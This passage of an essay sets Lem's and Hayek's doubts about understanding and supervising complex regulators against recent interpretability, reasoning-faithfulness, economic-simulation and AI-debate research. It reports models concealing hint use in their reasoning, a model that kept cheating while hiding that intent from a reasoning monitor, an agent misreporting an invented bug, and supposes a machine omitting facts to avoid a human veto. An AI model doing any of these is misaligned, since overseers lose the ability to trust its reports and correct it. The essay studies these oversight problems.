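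The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model wrote "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that each needed one unspoken step. The answer changed to fit the new word in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, the order in which a person would calculate them.

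These results partly explain why a model made a given decision. "It wrote 8 because it was thinking of a spider" is the kind of reason one person would accept from another, and the exchange shows that the word's pattern had an effect, though not how the network gets from "spider" to "8". The exchange failed in 30 to 46 per cent of cases. One likely reason, according to the researchers, is that the lens has patterns only for single tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads) shows up as two separate words, and a vaguer idea may not show up at all.

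The readable patterns make up a small part of what is inside the model. About 25 are typically active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. That share does not measure how much of the model researchers understand. In a test with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a readable part and a remainder. The readable part held about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but exchanging it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, against 28 per cent for the remainder. When they kept the remainder from acting through the readable patterns, its success rate fell to 6 per cent. For this sort of reasoning, the lens seems to find the part of the representation that most affects the answer.

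Other abilities don't depend on it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language it was reading, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model can also break its lines at the same width as the text above, which requires something like counting characters, without any number appearing in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

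Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares processing that a model doesn't report to the circuits that adjust a reader's posture and breathing without the reader noticing. The model uses a count that it doesn't report, which closely resembles Lem's example of a man who jumps a ditch using mathematics that he can't write down. Unlike the jumper, the model can be inspected from outside. Researchers know that the model has the count because its behaviour depends on it, and other methods may be able to locate it.

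The lens shows nothing readable in roughly the first third of the layers. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the method may fail there, and the researchers can't yet tell which. They also report no evidence that the rest of the network consists of separate modules with clear functions, so it isn't obvious how teams of experts could divide up the work as they do with an airliner. The "spider" results do count against Hayek's view that nobody can explain one mental event without explaining them all, at least if a partial explanation is enough. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's staff studying Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the method but not on the findings about Claude.

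Some newer tools describe what a model's internal numbers represent in whole sentences, which can express ideas that a list of single words can't. These descriptions are like the sage's shortened version of the king's library. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the tools take much more computation to run and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the model. A shortened version may therefore add things that were never in the original, as well as leave something out, as Lem worried.

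### What models write about their own reasoning

Lem gives a reason for caution about asking people to explain their own thinking. The equivalent for a model, and the simplest way to find out why it did something, would be to ask it or to read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. Researchers had asked chess players to think aloud, but most of the search for a good move took place below the level of language, without the players realising it. Tichomirov recorded their eye movements instead and found that "sudden" ideas followed a burst of very fast eye movements over the board, at a time when the player had no sense that an idea was coming.

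Lindsey and colleagues found the same kind of gap when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the answer, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That explanation presumably came from the many like it in the model's training text.

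Other researchers have tested written reasoning by planting hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a high score. The models learned to use the hint almost every time, and in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

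The written reasoning does contribute to the answer, though. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest readable patterns in a model, it got much worse at school maths problems that it had to answer at once, but lost far less if it could write out its working. The model probably uses the text for some of the work it would otherwise do internally. Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model did a task if the task is too hard to do without writing. A model also has some ability to report what is inside it. When the researchers added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to a model's calculations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought, it named the word in most trials.

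How far people can trust a model's written reasoning depends partly on how the model was trained. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on a programming task. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it was going to. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This is only one model, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models will give better explanations of what they do.

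### Complexity, training and effort

Builders of today's models therefore understand two of the five things fairly well, how they made the model and its general principle. Nobody understands the full mechanism of any large model. There are good explanations of a model's individual decisions for some simple questions, but hardly any for long, complicated tasks.

Engineers can predict a model's overall performance better than its individual answers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's average error on unseen text by using trial models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But to find out how GPT-4 would answer a particular question, OpenAI still had to run it. Engineers can safely test a copy of a model as often as they like, but only in situations they have thought of.

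Complexity can't be the only reason builders fail to understand their machines, because even small networks are hard to understand at first. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined a tiny network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours. Its method would have been hard to guess from outside. The network turned each number into angles and added the angles with formulas from trigonometry. The researchers worked this out in detail, so in this case study overcame a real lack of understanding.

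Large models are less complex than a brain, at least by a crude count. The human brain is usually estimated to have 100 trillion connections between cells, about a thousand times as many as the weights in a 100-billion-weight network. Yet the network's builders can't explain it. Lem and Hayek both expected people to stop understanding a machine when it matched or exceeded the complexity of a brain, but with trained networks this happens at a much lower level of complexity.

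The training method explains why. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and probably no one has read them all. But people wrote each part for a purpose, named it and often left a comment, so a programmer who needs to know what it does can usually find out. This is the joint understanding that Lem described. A trained network has no such names or comments, because training set its weights and no one had a reason for any particular one. Researchers therefore have to find its parts before they can divide up the work of understanding them.

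Training can also be part of the remedy. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers about honesty when somebody interrupted a task to ask for its reflections. They then tested it, without interruptions, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. On a scale where 1 is an outright lie, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the lens, and when the researchers removed 176 patterns of this kind, the score rose to 0.22. They could therefore trace a change in behaviour to something they could read inside the model. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive, removing such patterns undid only part of the improvement, and the rest remains unexplained.

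More effort would clearly help, since most of these methods are only a few years old, but a complete account of the mechanism would still be very long. Someone who read one weight per second without sleeping would need almost 3,200 years to read 100 billion weights, and would know very little at the end. Lem was probably right that no one person could grasp a complete account of a regulator that size. It is still unknown whether the account divides into parts that many people could learn separately, or whether a shorter version could answer the questions they care about.

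Lem's statement that no one can know how the regulator works is therefore too strong. His milder remark in "The Black Box", that the designer won't know because he won't need to, describes the present much better. Companies train networks because training produces abilities that nobody knows how to write by hand, and they can sell the result without being able to explain it. But training is only one way of building machines. This would fully support step 3 only if no other method could produce a good enough regulator, and neither Lem nor Hayek shows that.

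## Lem's thought experiment of a machine that runs an economy

Lem also asked what would happen if people put a black box in charge of an economy. He develops the example in "The Morality of Homeostats" and "The Dangers of Electrocracy". It starts with a steel mill that manages itself and ends with a machine that lowers a country's birth rate in a way neither the machine nor its supervisors can explain.

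### A steel mill that manages itself

Lem took the mill from Stafford Beer, who ran a group of more than seventy scientific staff at the British company United Steel. According to Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain*, Beer compared the automatic factories under discussion at a 1960 symposium to a dog whose spinal cord has been surgically disconnected from the higher parts of its brain. Such a factory has reflexes but would not survive a radical change in the market. Beer wanted to give it an artificial brain that would run the company "under the evolutionary criterion of survival". Managers would then decide only which of these factories to encourage and which to close. Pickering's article *The science of the unknowable* mentions that Beer also simulated a factory of this kind.

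Lem asks what such a factory may do to survive. Biologists don't call predators wicked for eating other animals, so may a steel mill ruin its competitors? Should it maximise output or profit? If steel is no longer needed, should it turn itself into a plastics factory? Beer left general decisions to a board of owners above the machine. Lem thinks this solves little, because the machine will still dismiss workers or cut their pay whenever the mill's efficiency requires it.

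Lem considers what would happen if several companies installed such machines. If the machines have to refer every awkward decision to a manager, the mills no longer regulate themselves. If the machines make those decisions themselves, one may do its job so well that it bankrupts all the other companies and brings down the national economy.

Ordinary companies also try to drive out their rivals, and governments restrain them by law. Lem considers writing labour law into every machine's program, but he expects this to shift some of the harm to others, such as competitors or foreign steel producers. He also expects a machine that takes workers' interests into account to produce less efficiently than one that doesn't.

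### Two plans to slow population growth

The obvious remedy is to put another machine in charge of these machines, to make them obey labour law, deal fairly with competitors and help end unemployment. Lem expects the regulating machine to begin badly. Because it learns from its mistakes, it may lead the country through a series of terrible crises before it improves. It may also report that two of its goals, such as automating production and reducing unemployment, conflict unless the state pays to retrain people.

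Suppose the machine eventually achieves stability. It then forecasts that the population will outgrow what the economy can provide and living standards will start to fall, perhaps next year or in thirty years. It also receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but cuts the number of days on which a woman can conceive from more than a hundred a year to a few. The machine decides to add tiny doses to the country's drinking water. The plan has to stay secret, because otherwise many people would drink from rivers and wells.

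Lem supposes that the builders have taken precautions. The program makes the machine publish every change it plans, and a human advisory body can stop it with a "safety brake". When the advisers stop the plan, the machine tries to encourage later marriages and make small families financially attractive. If that isn't enough, it uses a more indirect method.

In Lem's story, a medicine that prevents tooth decay also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation has no effect on fertility unless it combines with a second mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy. The machine has no information about genes or mutations and detects only that population growth falls as use of the tooth medicine rises. It reports this to the advisory body, whose scientists test the medicine on animals that haven't been given the baldness remedy and find no effect on fertility. The machine then promotes the medicine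 by every available means, and after some time population growth falls.

### Why nobody gets a warning

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the machine and the scientists can both be right. Suppose the two medicines act directly on couples instead of through inherited genes, and 40 per cent of couples use the baldness remedy. The entries give the number of children per couple.

| | No baldness remedy | Baldness remedy | Average |
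|---|---|---|---|
| No tooth medicine | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tooth medicine | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The machine has only the averages, which differ by 0.4 children. The scientists' animals correspond to the first column, which shows no difference.

Promoting the tooth medicine works because it really does lower the birth rate in a population that uses the baldness remedy. This differs from a mere correlation, such as the one between ice cream sales and drownings, which both rise in summer even though banning ice cream wouldn't save anyone from drowning. The machine can therefore predict the result of its action without representing how the result comes about. Lem insists that the machine only looks for statistical connections among an enormous number of social phenomena and is not an "electronic Satan".

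The rule about publishing plans worked the first time because anyone who read about a contraceptive in the water could see the problem. The second plan is to get more people to take a medicine for their teeth. The machine has reported everything it has, including the correlation, and no rule can make it publish a mechanism it doesn't represent.

Lem's scientists give up rather easily, since a negative result in animals doesn't explain the correlation in people. They could have checked the human records to see whether the effect depended on other medicines. With 1,000 medicines in use, there are 499,500 possible pairs. A computer can check them all, but at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, about 25,000 harmless pairs would look suspicious by chance. If the damage takes a generation to appear, the records also can't show its full extent until it is too late.

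If the advisers vetoed every plan that came with a worrying correlation, they would use the veto very often, and Lem thinks this would make the machine's regulation illusory and throw society into chaos. In Ashby's terms, each veto removes one of the regulator's responses, which can make outcomes more varied unless another response has the same effect.

In Lem's story the machine has plenty of alternatives, so after a veto it keeps regulating and keeps looking for ways to slow population growth. Suppose that 100 plans would do this. Eighty do harm that the advisers can see, 5 do harm that they can't, and 15 are harmless. An unsupervised machine that chose at random would do harm 85 per cent of the time. If the advisers veto the 80 plans whose harm they can see, the machine chooses among the other 20 and does harm 25 per cent of the time. The advisers prevent most of the harm, a point Lem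 doesn't acknowledge, but all the harm that remains is of a kind they can't see.

Lem also doubts that the advisers would represent everybody. He expects that such a body in the United States would have blocked free health care and pensions, as he says Congress did when President Kennedy proposed them. A veto can therefore protect its holders' interests even when the machine's plan is good.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

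Lem credits Wiener with foreseeing such consequences. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an imaginary bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt because the factory makes unsaleable bottles for six months before he learns that he should have stopped it. Wiener compares such machines with the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He argues that when people can't interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

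In the chapter Lem refers to, from the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener calls learning machines "literal-minded" and applies the point to nuclear war. A machine used in such a war could learn only from war games, so it would pursue whatever the games had counted as winning. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), quoted in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener worries about leaving decisions to a machine when people must ask it the right questions in advance without understanding how it works.

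Wiener's warning applies well to the drinking-water plan. The machine was supposed to protect living standards, and nobody had specified that people want to decide how many children to have. A better objective might have prevented the second scheme as well. If the machine had counted involuntary infertility as a harm, it could have used the correlation to avoid the tooth medicine, without any information about genes.

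Lem replies that nobody can list every such harm in advance. He suggests that, a century later, prosperity might turn out to have come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general decline in intelligence, since clever people make the machine's work harder. The tail is a joke, but builders really can list only the harms they have thought of.

Wiener is more careful than Lem about whether people can understand such machines. He allows that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but warns that this might take years or even generations. He also thinks the power to intervene is not enough. He compares the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because their nerves don't signal the position of their body. Lem's advisers are in much the same position, because they have a working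 brake but lack the information they need to decide when to use it.

### Three assumptions about the machine

The machine in Lem's example has a single fixed objective, no knowledge of causes and no ability to answer questions. These were reasonable assumptions about a statistical regulator in the 1960s, but not all of them hold for current systems.

The assumption of a fixed objective holds for many programs that learn from a numerical score, but only partly for language models. Developers choose the criteria for rewarding a model in training, but a user can later give it many different goals and change them during a conversation. Lem thought the objectives of a machine and a society might coincide at first and later diverge, because societies change their goals. That worry would apply again if an organisation told a language model to maximise a single number.

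The assumption that the machine has no information about causes fits language models least well. Their training text includes genetics and pharmacology, and a model could suggest testing the tooth medicine together with other common drugs. But the interaction in Lem's story is new, so a model that could list every known interaction might still miss it.

People can also question a language model, although the earlier experiments with planted hints show that its account of its reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Questioning Lem's machine would have achieved little, because it had no information about the mutations. The example therefore depends more on the machine's lack of information about causes than on its lack of explanations.

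Lem's machine can't deceive its advisers about the mutations because it knows no more about them than they do. A machine that understood the mutations but kept the same fixed objective wouldn't necessarily be safer. It could predict that a full explanation would lead to a veto, so leaving the mutations out would help it reach its objective.

### Tax policy in simulated economies

Lem opposed giving machines power over society but favoured using them to model social processes. Researchers have since built small systems that govern the economies of simulated societies. Most of this work concerns income tax. A government can redistribute more by raising rates, but higher rates may also discourage people from working.

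Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated world in which four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Some agents earn more than others for each house. Every agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to get as many coins as it can for as little work as possible. Extra coins are worth less to an agent that already has many. Another network, the planner, sets the tax rates for each of ten 100-step years. The program then shares the revenue equally among the agents.

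The planner had a fixed objective. In some runs it was the agents' average well-being, weighted toward those who earned less, and in others it was equality multiplied by productivity. According to *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, the planner started with no knowledge of the simulated world or of economics. It learned by changing the tax rates and observing how its score changed. Like Lem's machine, it could learn the effects of its actions without being told why they had those effects.

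Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates according to the distribution of income and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy of 100 agents who each made one decision, where the formula is optimal, the planner set almost the same rates. It did better than the formula in the larger world.

| Number of agents | Gain in weighted well-being | Gain in equality × productivity |
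|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 8% | over 12% |
| 10 | over 2% | 8.6% |

The planner achieved this even though high earners learned to avoid tax by moving income between years, which nobody had programmed them to do. The planner charged the highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on the incomes just above them. Suppose, to simplify, that the tax rate is zero on the first 40 coins earned each year, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on everything above 160. An agent who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 120 coins in tax, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second pays only 76.

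The simulation also contained a side effect similar to the one in Lem's story. When the planner raised the tax rate on a bracket that only the most skilled builder reached, the two poorest agents lost income. They lived by selling wood and stone, and prices fell because the builder bought less. Saez's formula leaves out such effects because it assumes that agents don't affect each other. Zheng and colleagues found this one by comparing what happened at different tax rates. They could investigate its cause because they could inspect everything in the simulation and run it as often as they liked.

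Zheng and colleagues still couldn't explain the tax schedules as a whole. The schedules differed from one map to another, and they write that, because of the complexity of the simulated worlds, "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation". Each world had at most ten inhabitants and its builders had written all its rules, so their inability to explain the schedules is fairly good evidence for Lem's view that a regulator can work well without anyone being able to say why. But their statement is about one set of results and doesn't prove that nobody could ever explain them.

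Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for use as real policy. A companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and doesn't endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage depends on how one defines welfare, and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. The ranking of the older tax systems in these experiments also depended on the definition of welfare. Saez's formula always beat a version of the US tax system on weighted well-being, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity.

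Later work has replaced the specially trained networks with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as both the planner and the 100 workers. Each worker had an earning ability based on US census data and a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The workers chose how many hours to work. Once per tax year, the planner could change the rate in each of seven tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. It received the results of earlier years as text, and instructions to experiment at first and later keep to what had worked.

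By the simulation's own measure, the planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over actual US rates, and a tuned version of Saez's schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The two results aren't independent, because the researchers found the better schedule by starting from the language model's and trying small changes. The tuned schedules did better in both of the paper's main comparisons, although the researchers write in their summary that the planner improves on Saez's solutions. The percentages are weak evidence about real Americans, since the same language model set the taxes and generated the workers' reactions and satisfaction.

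The experiment does show how much a regulator gains by waiting for its actions to take effect. When the planner could change taxes every 8 steps, it reached about 62 per cent of the best welfare the researchers had found. With tax years of 128 steps, which gave the workers time to adjust, it reached 90 per cent, and longer years brought no further gain. In Lem's story, the effect of the tooth medicine takes at least a generation to appear, so a machine that judged its policies after a year or two would miss it.

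Karten and colleagues also dropped the fixed objective in some runs and let the workers elect one of their own as planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply under some planners and drifted under others. Elections let the objective change but didn't ensure that it covered everyone's interests, which was also Lem's doubt about the advisory body.

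The candidates in these elections published their reasoning along with their tax plans. One wrote that its plan would protect its own income "while sounding fair to the median voter". A voter who read this would have learned something useful that the tax rates didn't reveal. Karten and colleagues consider such explanations an advantage over the earlier networks, but they didn't test whether the explanations were accurate.

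None of these simulations could have produced Lem's tooth medicine. The agents can do things that nobody programmed, such as avoiding tax, but only by combining actions the programmers gave them. A closer test would include a harm that develops slowly, results only from a combination of measures and doesn't affect the planner's score. The researchers could then give human reviewers the planner's reports and a veto, and measure how often they stopped the harm in time and how often they blocked harmless policies.

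## Whether people can supervise a regulator they cannot follow

The advisers in Lem's story about population growth could stop the regulator but had too little information to use that power well. Step 4 of Lem's argument, in "Doubts and Antinomies", is the more general claim that people can't really supervise a machine that takes more into account than they can.

Lem expects the machines that coordinate an economy to clash over investment, research and energy, so that other machines have to settle their disputes. At the top he imagines a "Planetary Coordinator" with an advisory board of people. The board can't work through the decisions unaided, so it uses its own machines to repeat the work of the machines it is meant to check. The two sets of machines may well reach different results. Lem compares them to people who take turns playing chess against the same opponent, since nobody would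 expect them all to make the same moves.

When the machines' results differ, somebody has to choose between them. The board could consult a third machine, but that one might disagree with both, and Lem rules out an endless series of machines. This situation is behind his dilemma that a coordinating machine is either pointless, because it handles no more variables than a person can, or too complex for a person to judge. If it is too complex, the controller "is not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is", since he only carries information from one machine to the other while they agree and can only toss a coin when they don't.

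Lem is too quick to call the less capable machines pointless. A pocket calculator handles no more variables than a clerk with a pencil, but people buy calculators because they are faster and make fewer mistakes. A machine that matched ten million households to a table of ten responses would be useful for the same reason, and an official could check any one of its decisions in seconds.

Lem's explanation of why the more capable machines disagree gives a reason to doubt that people must work through everything behind a decision to judge it. He says the machines will be "biased" because each weighs conflicting considerations differently. Suppose one machine recommends closing twenty rural hospitals to pay for a power station, and the other recommends keeping the hospitals and accepting more power cuts. If both predict the same consequences and differ only in how much weight they give to a long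 drive to hospital, people can choose between them on that basis rather than by tossing a coin. The board can also check whether the weights cause the disagreement by giving both machines the same weights and running them again. If the results still differ, the machines differ on the facts or in their calculations, and Lem's worry is more serious.

### When two machines disagree

Suppose two machines answer yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether a dam will survive a flood. Each is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 questions, both are right on 9,025 and both are wrong on 25. They disagree on the other 950.

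If the board tosses a coin on each of the 950, it gets about 475 right, which brings the total to 9,500, or 95 per cent. One machine alone would have done as well, so Lem is correct that a coin toss adds nothing. But a person who is right on 60 per cent of the disagreements gets 570 of them right, which raises the total to 9,595, or about 96 per cent. Errors fall from 500 to 405, a drop of almost a fifth, even though this person is far less reliable than either machine. A person who is right on only 40 per cent does worse than the coin.

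The second machine helps because the person can focus on the questions where the two disagree. A single machine gets only one answer in twenty wrong, but on every disputed question one of the two must be wrong. When the machines agree, they are wrong only 25 times in 9,050. A board that can't settle a dispute still learns that the answer is in doubt, so if the machines disagree about the dam, it can postpone building it or pay for a stronger one.

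All of this depends on the machines' errors being independent. If the machines tend to make the same mistakes, there are fewer disputes to settle and more errors go unnoticed. The table gives the number of errors in 10,000 answers.

| Share of each machine's errors that the other also makes | Disputed questions | Errors with a coin toss | Errors with a person right on 60% of disputes | Errors with a person right on every dispute |
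|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 950 | 500 | 405 | 25 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 450 | 250 |
| 80% | 200 | 500 | 480 | 400 |
| 100% | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If the machines share 80 per cent of their errors, even a perfect judge of their disputes can't prevent 400 of the 500 errors. The machines also look more trustworthy than before, because they agree on 98 per cent of questions.

Present AI systems probably share many errors, since companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. With the help of 45 scientists, it compares human and AI reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. Many of the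 shared criticisms were correct, so these figures don't show how often the systems are wrong together. But reviewers who notice the same things are likely to have the same blind spots. A board that wanted independent advice would therefore do better to use machines from different makers and to keep some human advisers who work without them.

### Machines that argue before a judge

Lem briefly considers "antagonistic" machines that control one another, but dismisses them because people wouldn't know what to do with contradictory results. AI researchers have since tried to make use of such contradictions. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Its proponents hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one, so that the judge can find the truth even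 when they couldn't work it out alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides for three turns, and the participant chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

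Another group could question only one copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. This didn't help them. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. They were in much the same position as a controller with a single machine to rely on.

A judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time does only slightly better than chance. In the example of the two machines, such a judge would raise accuracy from 95 to about 95.7 per cent. Carro and colleagues reached 65.3 per cent by combining the votes of several people and giving more weight to the confident ones, which would raise the machines' accuracy to about 96.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the debaters were copies of one model arguing assigned sides, whereas Lem's machines would really disagree.

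If the board had too many disputes for people to settle, it might want to use an older, simpler model as the judge, but the evidence for this is much less encouraging. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall may have been chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

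Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss each debate, after telling some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy. Adding more copies of one model therefore seems a poor way to supervise another model.

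Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weak AI judge. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five combinations of models tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. Most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

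The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the two combinations where it didn't help, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its objection as testimony. This made them much like Lem's controller, who passes information along without evaluating it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and that they tested only problems whose answers a program could verify.

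Debate may also be the wrong arrangement for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate for two stronger judges. A weak judge may find it easier to follow a resolution than to decide between two skilled advocates. But if both models held the same mistaken belief, they would have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge would hear no objection.

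### Checking an answer without following how it was found

The main reply to Lem is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take dozens of divisions by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, no matter how the numbers were found. If a regulator's decisions were like this, people could supervise it without understanding it.

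Some economic plans come with a check of this kind. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour and 180 planks. A chair takes 1 hour and 3 planks and is worth 30 coins. A table takes 2 hours and 2 planks and is worth 40. A machine recommends making 40 chairs and 30 tables, worth 2,400 coins in total. As evidence that no other plan would be worth more, it supplies two prices, 15 coins for an hour of labour and 5 for a plank.

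At these prices, the labour and wood in a chair cost 15 + 15 = 30 coins, and those in a table cost 30 + 10 = 40, which is exactly what the products are worth. So no plan can be worth more than all the labour and wood together, which come to

100 × 15 + 180 × 5 = 2,400 coins.

The recommended plan reaches this limit, so it must be the best one. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this without knowing how the machine found the plan. The method belongs to linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939 for planning production. With a million products, the board would need a computer for the multiplications, but a very simple program could do them.

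The check shows only that the plan is best for the figures in the problem. If a chair really takes two hours to make, or if people need beds, a bad plan will pass the check. Somebody also has to decide that a table is worth 40 coins. These are large exceptions, but they differ from the obstacle Lem describes, because the number of variables no longer prevents people from judging the plan.

### Proofs that a computer can check

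Mathematics is the clearest test of how far checking can replace understanding. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost fourteen years to check them all.

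OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. Someone who trusts that program can accept a theorem without reading the proof, however long or strange it is. This is a counterexample to Lem's claim that a person faced with a cleverer machine can't reach an independent judgement. The person still relies on a machine, but it is far simpler than the one being supervised, and other people have tested it for years.

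The release also shows how errors can get through without such a check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the cause was a wrong sign, which invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and that the company revised fourteen others. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but was concerned about the more than half that had not been checked by computer.

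Lean can confirm that a theorem follows, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one everybody wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, as a written proof and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result may be correct while the written proof explains a different argument from the one Lean checked.

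People may also have a correct result they can't learn from. The mathematician Melissa Lee described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of their favourite problems. For a regulator this might not matter, since the board mainly needs to know whether to accept a decision. But a board that accepted decisions for years without understanding them would be poorly prepared to change the regulator's goals or manage without it.

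Checking a machine's work also requires access to it. In October, OpenAI said that its model had made progress on another famous problem, from particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Outsiders cannot yet check the claim. People supervising a regulator would face the same difficulty if its owner decided what they could examine.

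### Why policies are harder to check than proofs

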